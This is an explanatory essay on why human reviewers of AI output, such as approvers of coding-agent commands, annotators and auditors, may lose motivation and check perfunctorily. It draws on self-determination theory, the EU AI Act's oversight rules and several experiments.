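# Why human reviewers of AI output may stop checking with care as their motivation fades

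## Who reviews AI output, and what makes a person check with care?

Human reviewers rate, approve, correct or audit what an AI system produces, and their review protects people only if they check the output carefully. Developers use human review to train models, companies use it to stop mistakes before they do damage, and European law will require it for some systems from December 2027.

A programmer might give a job to a coding agent, an AI program that writes code and runs commands on the programmer's machine. A few minutes in, the agent stops and shows a command for the programmer to approve. The programmer reads it, sees that it only lists some files, and approves it. By mid-afternoon the programmer has seen sixty of these commands, nearly all harmless, and now approves each one before reading to the end. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from Anthropic, which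 makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls this "approval fatigue".

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe and right to approve. Users also reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they do sometimes refuse, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a file listing does. In an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would have done them little harm, and Anthropic published the result in a post that argues for fewer manual prompts. Even allowing for both,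 it seems unlikely that most of the testers had read the command.

An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default on most of its plans, instead of the human click. Manual prompts still return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the company also recommends that users check the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

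### Annotators, approvers and auditors

The programmer is an approver, someone whose consent the system needs before an output takes effect. Michael Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, expects the role to spread to radiologists who sign off scans that an AI has read and compliance officers who wave through transactions that a model has sorted. With a coding agent, the approver has to check both the code and the actions the agent takes while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code.

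An annotator usually works earlier, while engineers are still training the model. The annotator typically reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Engineers use large numbers of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the ones annotators picked usually score higher. Then they train the original model to write answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the original model directly on the choices. Ratings and written corrections can serve the same purpose, and all of these are called human feedback. Engineers also use human feedback to evaluate models they have already trained.

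Careless annotation does more harm when many annotators take the same shortcut than when they click at random. Random clicks add noise, some of which can average out with more data. But if many annotators prefer the longer answer without checking whether it is true, the reward model will score length highly and the original model will learn to be long-winded.

An auditor samples outputs after they have taken effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The 159 students on the course worked through exercises with an AI chat assistant. The tutors read anonymised logs of these conversations, looked for bad behaviour by the assistant, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The students had already read the assistant's answers by then, so finding a wrong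 explanation could at best help later students. The roles of reviewers can overlap. The tutors' comments were also human feedback for the assistant, although the lecturer wanted to establish their quality first and they were fed into the assistant only once.

Faas and colleagues borrow a distinction between a person *in* the loop, without whom the process yields no output, and a person *on* the loop, who stands outside the process and can change or override its output. An approver is in the loop, but on this account one who approves output as a matter of routine provides no oversight. To count as an overseer, the approver must be willing and able to refuse approval.

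### What a signature proves

Scrutiny means examining an output thoroughly enough that the reviewer would probably find a real error if there were one. Perfunctory review goes through the required steps without the attention needed to find errors. Because scrutiny depends on what would have happened had the output been bad, a signature cannot show which of the two took place.

An approval shows only that someone had the chance to check a command. Suppose an agent requests a hundred commands in a day, all of them safe. One programmer who reads every line and another who reads none could both approve all hundred, leaving identical logs and results. If three of the commands are dangerous and the careful programmer rejects them, the logs will differ in three entries, but a manager reading them couldn't tell which programmer was right without examining the commands again. Finding out whether someone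 checked requires independent knowledge of the right answer, which Anthropic's experimenters had when they planted a command they knew to be dangerous.

The lack of a recorded human review is weak evidence that no person checked the work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) that AI agents submitted to popular software projects. About 13,000 of them had a recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 7,625 of these, about 59 per cent, while people alone reviewed 1,316 and the rest had comments from both. These counts can miss human checking, because a project's maintainers can read a change closely without leaving a comment.

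People who check one part of their work carefully may still neglect the rest. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents tended to check less closely. Of these, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

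Inspecting diffs, which show the lines of code that have changed, was the only habit associated with more careful approval across several types of action. Developers who did this were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of sensitive files without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But careful people may also be more likely to open diffs, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

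All these figures are self-reports from people the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey panel, so they are poor estimates for programmers in general. They probably don't overstate carelessness, though, because few people claim to be more careless than they are.

Review can also become perfunctory because reviewers have too little time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the time available. An auditor with 400 minutes to review 100 reports that need ten minutes each has a coverage ratio, C divided by V × L, of 0.4. The auditor can leave sixty reports unread or spend four minutes on each of the 100, and will find fewer errors either way. Naito offers the inequality as a hypothesis about institutions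 and has not fitted it to data, though the basic point hardly needs it. Even a highly motivated auditor would miss errors under these conditions, so a careless approval doesn't always mean the reviewer lacked motivation.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act contains a well-known legal rule on human review. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, and the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The purpose of the oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The system must reach the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it, in a form that enables the overseers to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

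- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

When a system identifies people remotely by face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions include some police and border uses.

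Everything on the list concerns what the overseer is "enabled" to do, and nothing in the article concerns whether the overseer wants to do it. Hallsworth complains that the Act "says nothing" about whether these people will have the skills, attention or motivation for the work. The complaint goes too far on skills, because the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The clause on automation bias at least touches on attention. Hallsworth is right about motivation, unless a court interprets "support" broadly enough to include it.

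The omission matters more on some accounts of oversight than on others. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Applied to the programmer, they are:

- causal power: the reject button really stops the command;
- epistemic access: the programmer knows enough to recognise a dangerous command and what to do about it;
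- self-control: the programmer is alert and free enough to act on that knowledge;
- fitting intentions: the programmer wants to prevent harm.

Sterz and colleagues examined the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which lists the same five abilities as the current version. They found provisions that correspond to causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but "little direct equivalent in the legal text" for fitting intentions. They add that the Act's heavy penalties encourage compliance. That is true of the companies that provide and deploy these systems, but it may not be true of the person reviewing the output, because a company worried about fines may simply add another box for that person to tick.

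In their scheme, motivation supports self-control, the intention to prevent harm, and the effort of staying informed. It does not add causal power, since even a motivated reviewer cannot stop a system with a disconnected stop button. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adapts the scheme for interface designers and suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely.

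Article 14 does not apply yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed it. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as those in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

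Even then, Article 14 will not cover many reviewers. It applies to high-risk systems in use, so it excludes annotators who compare answers for training, and an ordinary coding agent is not in itself high-risk. Where the article does apply, somebody will have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether the oversight works. With a checklist, an assessor can confirm that there is a stop button and a trained person beside it, but not that the person is paying attention.

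### Words for wanting to check

Psychologists often describe motivation in terms from self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from experiments Deci published in 1971. Deci and Ryan (2008) hold that the type of motivation generally matters more than the amount, whereas many earlier theories focused on the amount and treated more as better. In review work, this would mean that two approvers who are equally eager to get through the queue may differ greatly in how well they check it, depending on why they are doing it.

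Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Deci measured it by timing how long people kept at a task when they were left alone with other things to do and no reward for continuing (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, *Beyond Reinforcement*). A programmer who keeps reading an agent's bug fix after approving it, out of curiosity about how it works, is intrinsically motivated.

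The theory ties this kind of motivation to three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of being the source of one's own actions, or of acting in line with one's own values. An auditor who follows a strict protocol still acts autonomously if they agree with the reasons for it. Competence is the sense of being effective and of having chances to use and develop one's abilities. An annotator who learns which of last week's ratings were mistaken can feel more competent, while one who gets no feedback has little evidence of being effective. Relatedness is the sense of connection with other people and of mutual care. The statistics tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed missed this connection when they read the logs of students they could not identify. They also raised a concern about competence, doubting whether their comments changed anything.

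Most people who review AI output do it for some reason other than enjoyment. Self-determination theory calls this motivation extrinsic, and Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, argue that the degree to which people experience it as their own varies a great deal. For example, annotators may have different reasons for checking the facts in both answers before choosing between them. An annotator who checks only because a supervisor inspects a sample of the work is motivated by external regulation, and according to Psychology Notes HQ's *Self-Determination Theory*, the checking tends to stop when the inspections do. One who checks to avoid feeling guilty, without having accepted the purpose of the checking, is motivated by introjection. Another may find fact-checking tedious but do it because they believe people will rely on the finished model, which is identified motivation.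 Someone who simply likes finding false claims has intrinsic motivation.

A chart from the Financial Planning Association (2025), based on Ryan and Deci's work, divides this range into two main groups. External and introjected motives are forms of controlled motivation, which people feel as pressure, while identified and intrinsic motives are forms of autonomous motivation, which people feel as willingness. An annotator who feels guilty therefore has controlled motivation and one who believes in the work has autonomous motivation, though the two may look much the same to an observer. Below this range is amotivation, the state of a reviewer who sees no value in checking and doesn't intend to do it.

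People can move along the range through internalisation, the process of coming to accept an externally required activity as worth doing. A new auditor might read five conversations a week because the contract requires it, then find one in which the assistant taught a student a wrong formula, and from then on read them for the students' sake. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) reviewed laboratory and field studies of learning and concluded that settings which satisfy the three needs help people internalise a task. Internalisation is probably a more realistic hope for review work than intrinsic motivation, because a programmer is unlikely to find the sixtieth permission prompt of the day interesting but might still think it worth reading.

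Rewards, penalties and monitoring can also reduce a person's own motivation, an effect called crowding out. An annotator who used to look up doubtful claims out of curiosity, and who then receives a bonus for each accurate rating, may stop looking them up once the bonus ends. *Self determination theory and work motivation* (Gagné and Deci, 2005) lists tangible rewards, deadlines, surveillance and evaluation among the things that tend to weaken a person's sense of autonomy, and employers who want careful reviewing will be tempted to use all of them.

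## Why would checking AI output wear motivation down?

Motivation may fall even when nobody offers a bonus or stands over the reviewer, because checking may itself give people little reason to go on wanting to do it. The argument for this needs four claims:

1. Checking what an AI system has made satisfies fewer of a person's basic psychological needs than making it would.
2. People whose needs go unmet in a task lose autonomous motivation for it.
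3. People with less autonomous motivation put less effort into checking.
4. Less effort lets more errors through.

The argument fails if any of its four claims is false. For example, programmers may prefer reading an agent's code to writing the dull parts themselves, and annotators may lose all interest in the work but still check every fact because they need the job. Someone who thinks each claim is 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument a probability of about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if the argument fails, reviewers could still check carelessly for other reasons, such as lack of time.

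In *Optimizing Decision-Maker's Intrinsic Motivation for Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Buçinca (2024) designs AI advice tools meant to make people want to think, by supporting their needs for competence and autonomy. Researchers who design such tools have tended to assume that people will engage with the advice by default, an assumption Buçinca rejects. Buçinca leaves aside relatedness, the need to feel connected to others, which may matter for reviewers too.

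### What each need predicts

Reviewing seems to leave less room for autonomy than making does, even when the reviewer has the final say. Someone who writes an answer decides what it will cover and how to approach it, while a reviewer starts after the AI has made those choices. A programmer can only accept or refuse the command a coding agent has picked. An annotator who thinks both answers misunderstand the question still has to mark one of them as better.

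Self-determination theory distinguishes autonomy from having the final say. *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) illustrates the difference with two studies of elderly people in care. Langer and Rodin encouraged residents to take more responsibility for themselves and offered them choices, and 18 months later those residents were still healthier than a comparison group. Schulz let residents control only the hours at which volunteers visited them, and their health declined after the visits stopped. The end of the visits alone might explain that decline, so the comparison is loose. But someone who approves an AI's commands could similarly decide what happens to each one and still feel that the approval prompts are an imposition.

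The prediction about autonomy may not hold for every reviewer. Deci and Ryan (2000) distinguish autonomy from independence, so a programmer who chose to delegate a job, and who wanted the agent to ask before deleting anything, may feel no loss of autonomy. Making reviewers think for themselves does not necessarily restore autonomy either. In earlier experiments, Buçinca tried several ways of forcing people to think, such as having them make their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation. These measures reduced overreliance on the AI, but people disliked them, possibly because the pressure to think came from outside.

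The argument about competence looks stronger. Suppose an auditor reads 200 outputs a day, two of which are faulty, and has a catch rate (the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags) of 50 per cent. The auditor flags one output and approves the other 199, while a colleague who reads nothing approves all 200. A day of careful reading has produced one extra flag, and if nobody ever tells the two reviewers what they missed, neither has much evidence of being good or bad at the job.

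The difficulty of a task also affects motivation. Deci and colleagues argue that people are most motivated by tasks slightly beyond their present skill, since easier tasks bore them and much harder ones make them anxious. A review queue can easily contain both kinds, such as a harmless file listing and then a mathematical proof that the reviewer can't understand.

In one of Deci's 1971 experiments, students who were told they were doing well at a puzzle kept spending as much time on it when left alone, while those who were told nothing spent less time on it than before. Many reviewers also hear nothing about how they are doing, but this is weak evidence because, as Ryan and colleagues concede, the samples were small and the groups differed from the start. Telling reviewers what they missed might not help either. Deci and colleagues say that negative feedback tends to lower intrinsic motivation.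 They thought it might serve as a challenge if people delivered it without criticism, but added that this was not well studied.

A reviewer may also conclude that checking is futile. Deci and Ryan describe research in which people lost the intention to recycle because they doubted their ability or thought it would make no difference to the environment. The statistics tutors who doubted whether their comments changed the AI assistant may have been starting to lose motivation for a similar reason. None of this applies to a security specialist who expects to find faults, finds them, and sees the programmers fix them. The prediction about competence applies to checking where errors are rare and feedback is missing.

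Relatedness is harder to assess. An approver often works alone with the agent, and an annotator may never meet a colleague or anyone who uses the finished model. Deci and Ryan think relatedness affects intrinsic motivation less directly than the other two needs do, because people enjoy playing solitaire and hiking alone. They give it a larger role in internalisation, since people tend to adopt the values of those they feel connected to. An annotator who knows nobody on the project has no such group to adopt standards from.

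A friendly supervisor may not fix this. Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues (2018), in *Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance*, argue that people who feel connected and competent but not autonomous may do a task merely to please someone or to avoid feeling disloyal. In a study they cite of women who exercised, feeling connected, but not feeling autonomous, was associated with more guilt-driven motivation, while all three feelings helped predict whether the women valued the exercise. If this account is right, annotators who like their supervisor but have no say in the work would check dutifully but somewhat unwillingly.

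### The same check can inform or control

Employers can try to supply the missing feedback with bonuses, scores and spot checks. Cognitive evaluation theory, the oldest part of self-determination theory, predicts when this will help. Deci proposed it to explain the early experiments, and Deci and Ryan formalised it in 1980. It holds that any reward has a controlling aspect and an informational one. If the controlling aspect is more prominent, people see the reward as the cause of what they do, feel less autonomous and lose intrinsic motivation. Their intrinsic motivation rises if the informational aspect is more prominent, because they learn that they are good at something they have chosen to do. Feedback can also convince people that they are incompetent, and they may then stop trying.

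The same check can have opposite effects on motivation, depending on what it means to the person being checked. Suppose a manager plants ten errors in an auditor's queue and the auditor finds eight. The theory predicts that the auditor's motivation will hold up or improve if the manager goes through the two missed errors with the auditor and asks what made them hard to see, but will fall if the manager points out that the standard is nine.

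To test the effect of wording, Ryan, Mims and Koestner offered two groups of college students $3 for doing well at puzzles, in a 1983 experiment that Deci and Ryan describe in their 1987 review. One group heard that it would get the money if it "performed well", and the other if it "performed well, as you should". After each of three puzzles, the experimenters praised the students in matching words. The students who had heard "as you should" felt more pressure and were less intrinsically motivated afterwards. Both groups received the reward, so the difference came from the wording. Ryan and colleagues also report that, in the same study, rewards for doing a task or for doing it well were more likely to undermine intrinsic motivation than no reward or a reward without either condition.

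People under pressure to get results from others may pass that pressure on. In another experiment in the 1987 review, researchers asked people to teach others to solve puzzles for 20 minutes, and told some of the teachers that they were responsible for bringing their students up to high standards. These teachers talked about three times as much as the others, used more words such as "must" and "should", and tended to give away the solutions. Their students assembled twice as many puzzles as the other students but solved only a fifth as many on their own. A manager who has to show regulators that human oversight is taking place could put similar pressure on reviewers, and get more completed reviews but less scrutiny.

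Cognitive evaluation theory risks being circular, because Deci and Ryan use an event's effect on intrinsic motivation as one criterion for deciding whether people tend to experience that event as controlling. If a spot check lowers reviewers' motivation and a researcher calls it controlling for that reason, no result could count against the theory. The $3 experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters chose the controlling words beforehand and measured how pressured the students felt. An employer who wants to use the theory would need to do something similar, such as asking reviewers whether a new scoring scheme feels like help or pressure before examining its effect on their work.

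### What if checking was never interesting?

The experiments behind cognitive evaluation theory mostly used activities that people enjoy, such as puzzles and drawing. Few people would enjoy approving permission prompts. If reviewers start with almost no intrinsic motivation, neither unmet needs nor a clumsy bonus can reduce it much. Lost enjoyment therefore doesn't seem to explain why reviewers stop checking. Gagne and Deci acknowledge a related difficulty, that the simple division between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation made the theory hard to apply to work.

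Self-determination theorists reply that people can do a dull task willingly if they have internalised the reasons for it. Their main early experiment, which Deci, Eghrari, Patrick and Leone published in 1994, happened to use a task that resembles review work. University students searched a computer screen for random dots of light and pressed a key whenever they saw one. The experimenters varied three things that they expected to help the students accept the task:

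- a rationale, which explained why the task was worth doing;
- an acknowledgement that the students might find it boring;
- wording that emphasised choice and avoided pressure.

Some students got all three supports, some got none, and others got one or two. After the working period, the students had a free-choice period in which they could keep looking for dots or do something else. They then filled in a questionnaire about how free they had felt, how much they valued the task and how much they had enjoyed it. According to Deci and Ryan, each support increased how much dot-watching students chose to do and how much they said they valued and enjoyed it.

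Some students kept watching for dots even with little or no support, apparently for different reasons than the well-supported students. Among those who had received two or three of the supports, students who continued longer tended to feel freer, value the task more and enjoy it more. Among those who had received one or none, the correlations were reversed, and students who continued longer tended to feel less free and enjoy the task less. The researchers concluded that the well-supported students had accepted the task as worth doing, while the others had only introjected it, meaning that they kept going because they felt they ought to. Measuring only how long students continued would not have revealed this difference.

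The experiment only partly answers the objection. It measured whether students carried on, rather than how many dots they caught. It also built up attachment to the task in a single sitting among students who had none, whereas the worry about reviewers is that they will lose an existing attachment over months. A 2008 experiment by Jang comes closer to that worry. Students who heard a rationale before a statistics lesson stayed engaged throughout, while the engagement of those who heard none declined. But that was still a single lesson, and Vansteenkiste and colleagues, who review both experiments, describe no case in which researchers tried to wear down an acceptance that people already had.

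If internalisation can make people willing to watch a screen for dots, dullness alone need not wear down reviewers' motivation. But Vansteenkiste and colleagues hold that internalisation requires people both to see why the activity matters to them and to find their needs satisfied while thinking about it and doing it. A morning's training can give reviewers a good explanation of why checking matters. If the job then offers no choice, no evidence of skill and no contact with anyone, the theory predicts that the explanation won't keep them motivated for long.

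The argument should therefore concern autonomous motivation, not just enjoyment. A reviewer who is bored by every output but believes in the work is still autonomously motivated. Some evidence suggests that belief matters more than enjoyment for doing a task well. In studies of school and university students by Burton and colleagues, summarised by Vansteenkiste and colleagues, intrinsic motivation (enjoying the task) mainly predicted well-being, while identified motivation (believing in its value) predicted performance.

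An employer might try to create that belief with frightening stories of what happens when reviewers miss something. *Fear and the internalization of external regulation*, a study of mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests that people may internalise a demand more deeply when the issue behind it stirs strong emotion. It predicts that this will matter most for introjection, so fear might produce reviewers who check because they would feel guilty if they didn't. The survey of developers who use coding agents offers little support for the idea, since those who knew of a worrying incident or practice tended to check less closely than the others.

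### What would refute each claim

To test the claim that checking satisfies fewer needs than making, researchers could randomly assign people to write or check the same material for the same pay. The claim would fail if both groups reported equal autonomy, competence and relatedness. The writing would have to include its usual tedious parts, because people could be better off if an AI system took over only those. For annotators who never wrote the answers, it would be fairer to compare checking with the other jobs open to them.

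An employer could test whether unmet needs lower autonomous motivation by telling a randomly chosen half of its auditors each week which errors they had caught and missed. If these auditors came to feel more competent but were no more willing to check than before, that would count against the claim. The best measure of willingness would be how much they check when checking is optional. A person who reports feeling free at work will probably also report working willingly, so a correlation between two questionnaires could arise mostly because they ask similar questions.

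The link between motivation and effort may be the weakest part of this explanation. Deci and Ryan report a study of schoolchildren in which guilt-driven, or "introjected", motivation was associated with trying hard, as was valuing the work. Fear of dismissal might likewise keep a reviewer reading. The claim that reviewers check less carefully as they lose autonomous motivation would be false if those who had lost it kept opening as many files and reading them as closely for months. An hour-long laboratory experiment couldn't settle this, because Vansteenkiste and colleagues associate introjected motivation with effort at first but with dropping out in the longer term.

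Time spent reading would be a poor measure of that effort. In a study of political engagement that Deci and Ryan cite, people who followed politics because they valued it tended to seek out information, while those who felt they ought to follow it relied more on other people's opinions and were easier to persuade. A reviewer who checks an output out of obligation might spend as long on it as one who values the work, yet simply accept it.

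Finally, reviewers who make less effort might still catch just as many errors. Some errors are obvious at a glance, and others are too subtle for any amount of reading to reveal. The claim that less effort lets more errors through would fail if, on outputs whose faults were already known, reviewers who made less effort had the same catch rate and false alarm rate (the share of sound outputs wrongly flagged) as other reviewers. Experimenters need both figures, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every error without reading anything.

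## Does checking or approving AI work lower motivation in experiments?

A classroom experiment comes fairly close to a randomised comparison of checking with making. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story on their own, and on a second day to write another with ChatGPT. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

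- Human Confirmation: ChatGPT found the idea, outlined the story, drafted it and edited it, and the student could only accept or reject the results.
- Human Creativity: the student found the idea and wrote the outline alone, then accepted or rejected ChatGPT's drafting and editing.
- Copilot: the student and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

The students who could only confirm or reject were the least satisfied with the process on the second day. In essays about the experience, they expressed less pride in their stories than the other students did, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

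Students in the confirmation group rated the process as less flexible than writing alone, with the average falling from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, and the other groups showed no comparable fall. But when Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each group's ratings of the process changed from the first day to the second, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, which weakens the evidence. Overall satisfaction in the confirmation group was no higher than on the first day, while the other two groups improved on several related ratings. Students who approved AI work may therefore have missed the pleasure of a good collaboration without being much less happy than when they wrote alone.

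The Human Creativity group also spent the second half of the job accepting or rejecting text that ChatGPT had written, and they were among the more satisfied students. They seem to have tolerated approving text because they had already decided what the story was about. A programmer who writes a detailed plan and then approves the agent's code is in a similar position, while an annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's question is more like the students in the confirmation group.

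The students weren't really reviewers, though. They had come to write a story, and the researchers told the confirmation group not to offer any ideas, which would frustrate most writers. Someone who takes a job checking things doesn't expect to write, so they wouldn't be disappointed in that way. The study also measured satisfaction, which is related to motivation but distinct from it, and lasted a single session with ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. Hosanagar and Ahn accept that confirming might suit routine, repetitive tasks that give people no personal satisfaction anyway. Approving file listings is probably one of those tasks.

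Other researchers have asked people to imagine such jobs. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) describes three experiments by Zhang and Amos with 702 Americans in all. Participants read about a person who did creative work alone, wrote prompts for an AI system, or corrected what the AI had produced. They judged both kinds of AI work less meaningful than working alone, and Zhang and Amos attributed the difference to less autonomy and fewer chances to use one's skills. The effect was strongest among people who value work for its own sake. These results are almost exactly what self-determination theory predicts, but people who imagine a job may report how they think it ought to feel, and the theory draws on much the same intuitions.

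### Does it matter that an AI made it?

In their own experiment, Nikolova and colleagues gave 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people an actual review task, which was to rate three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but about half read that a marketing professional had written them and the others that AI-powered marketing software had. Participants rated how meaningful they found the task, from 1 to 7, before and after judging the slogans. At the end they could suggest a slogan of their own.

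This design compares checking an AI's work with checking a person's work, so it does not show how either compares with making something. The researchers did not predict the direction of the result. People might feel that a human check matters more when a machine did the writing, or that the machine has already done the valuable part and they are only rubber-stamping it.

Meaning fell slightly more among people who thought an AI had written the slogans, by 0.087 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person in the AI group would have the larger fall about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two countries' samples.

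There was a bigger change among the people who thought a human had written the slogans. Between the first rating and the second, the meaning they saw in the task fell by 0.13 points in the United States and 0.47 points in the Netherlands. The Dutch fall is more than six times the estimated effect of the AI label there. Perhaps a few minutes of reviewing makes reviewing seem less worthwhile, whoever produced the work. Participants may also have found these slogans weak, or answered in a more measured way the second time. Every group in the experiment rated slogans, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

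The AI label had a clearer effect on whether people volunteered a slogan of their own. About 26 per cent of all participants did so, and the label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13 per cent of the average. The reduction was about 4.5 points in the Netherlands and under one point in the United States, but this difference could be due to chance, so it does not show that Americans are unaffected. A larger problem for this report is that the result concerns writing slogans rather than checking them. Someone could rate all three slogans with great care and then decline to write a fourth.

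Abel and Johnson (2025), as summarised by Nikolova and colleagues, found the opposite effect on effort. They gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written, and told some that the author was human and others that it was ChatGPT. Participants could then transcribe text to read the ending. Those who thought ChatGPT had written the story transcribed about 19 per cent more words in one minute.

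The two results are hard to compare. Only people who chose to go on did the typing, and if the ChatGPT label put off less interested readers, those who remained would have been unusually keen. They were also working for something they wanted, while the people who offered slogans got nothing for it. Abel and Johnson's participants spent just as long reading the story when it was labelled as ChatGPT's, though they rated it less creative and less authentic. Reading time is a poor measure of attention, but this result gives no sign that people skim a text because they believe a machine wrote it.

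The two experiments suggest that knowing an AI did the work has little effect on how people feel about judging it. If reviewers of AI output lose motivation, the cause is more likely to be what the job allows them to do.

### Overruling the machine or obeying it

In an experiment reported in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024), 102 students played the last worker on a snowshoe assembly line at a training factory in Aix-en-Provence. Each student received 30 nearly finished snowshoes, including six in which the researchers had planted a defect. The student recorded whether each snowshoe was defective and finished assembling the sound ones.

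One group inspected the snowshoes without help. A second group saw an AI system's suggested verdict and then decided for themselves, knowing that the system would miss one of the six defects. In the third group the system decided, always correctly, and the students carried out its decisions. (There was no real AI in the experiment. The screen displayed verdicts that the researchers had prepared.)

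Students who could overrule the system reported more identified motivation, meaning they saw more value in the task, than those who had to obey it. They did not report more intrinsic motivation, or enjoyment of the task. This fits the earlier suggestion that reviewers can more realistically be expected to internalise the value of their work than to enjoy it. Feelings of competence did not differ between the groups and were high in all of them, perhaps because the task was easy.

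The students who checked the AI's suggestions were also no less motivated than those who inspected the snowshoes unaided. This counts against the idea that checking a machine's judgements is demotivating in itself. It does not show whether checking is worse for motivation than making, because all three groups worked on an inspection line and did about the same small amount of assembly.

The results for autonomy are less certain because two accounts of them conflict. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* reports that students who could overrule the AI felt significantly more autonomous than those who obeyed it. A doctoral thesis, *Exploring Psychosocial, Cognitive, and Behavioural Factors in Supply Chain Operations* (Passalacqua, 2024), appears to describe the same students, since their average age is the same and their test results are almost identical. But in the thesis, the significant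 difference is between students who obeyed the AI and students who had no AI. One of the two accounts probably has its labels mixed up. In both, the students who obeyed felt the least autonomous.

The thesis also follows about ten students from each group through a second round of 30 snowshoes. Identified motivation fell significantly among those who obeyed the AI, and intrinsic motivation fell significantly among those who had no AI. Neither fell significantly among those who could overrule the AI, who also came to feel more competent. These results don't show that the power to overrule protects motivation. Identified motivation fell in that group too, by about half as much as among the students who obeyed, and ten people are too few to show whether such a fall is real. The three groups also did not differ significantly on any type of motivation in the second round.

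The students without AI lost interest, which suggests that inspection can become tedious even when no AI is involved. To show that AI causes reviewers' boredom, a study would need to compare them with people reviewing human work.

*Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the thesis study, advises managers to adopt "confirm-or-override" systems to keep workers motivated. But the students in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment were least satisfied when they could only confirm or reject. The two findings are compatible because the factory experiment compared confirming with obeying a machine, while the classroom experiment compared it with deciding what to write. Confirming seems to fall between the two, as one would expect if motivation depends on how much people get to decide.

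The factory result has another possible explanation. The students who could overrule the AI knew it would miss a defect, while those who obeyed it knew it was always right. The first group therefore had a reason to look as well as the power to decide, and either could have made the task seem worthwhile. A programmer who approves commands from an agent that is almost never wrong formally has the same power to overrule it, but has less reason to look and may feel more like the students who obeyed.

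Employers can also conclude less from this because the participants were students paid €40 for a laboratory session. A factory inspector who does the same job for years may feel differently.

### Going back to work without AI

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. (This is a different team from the one that surveyed developers about coding agents.) Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting emails and brainstorming. According to Fortune (2025), some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second alone, while others did both without help. The experiments did not test reviewing, although it is easy to cite them as if they did.

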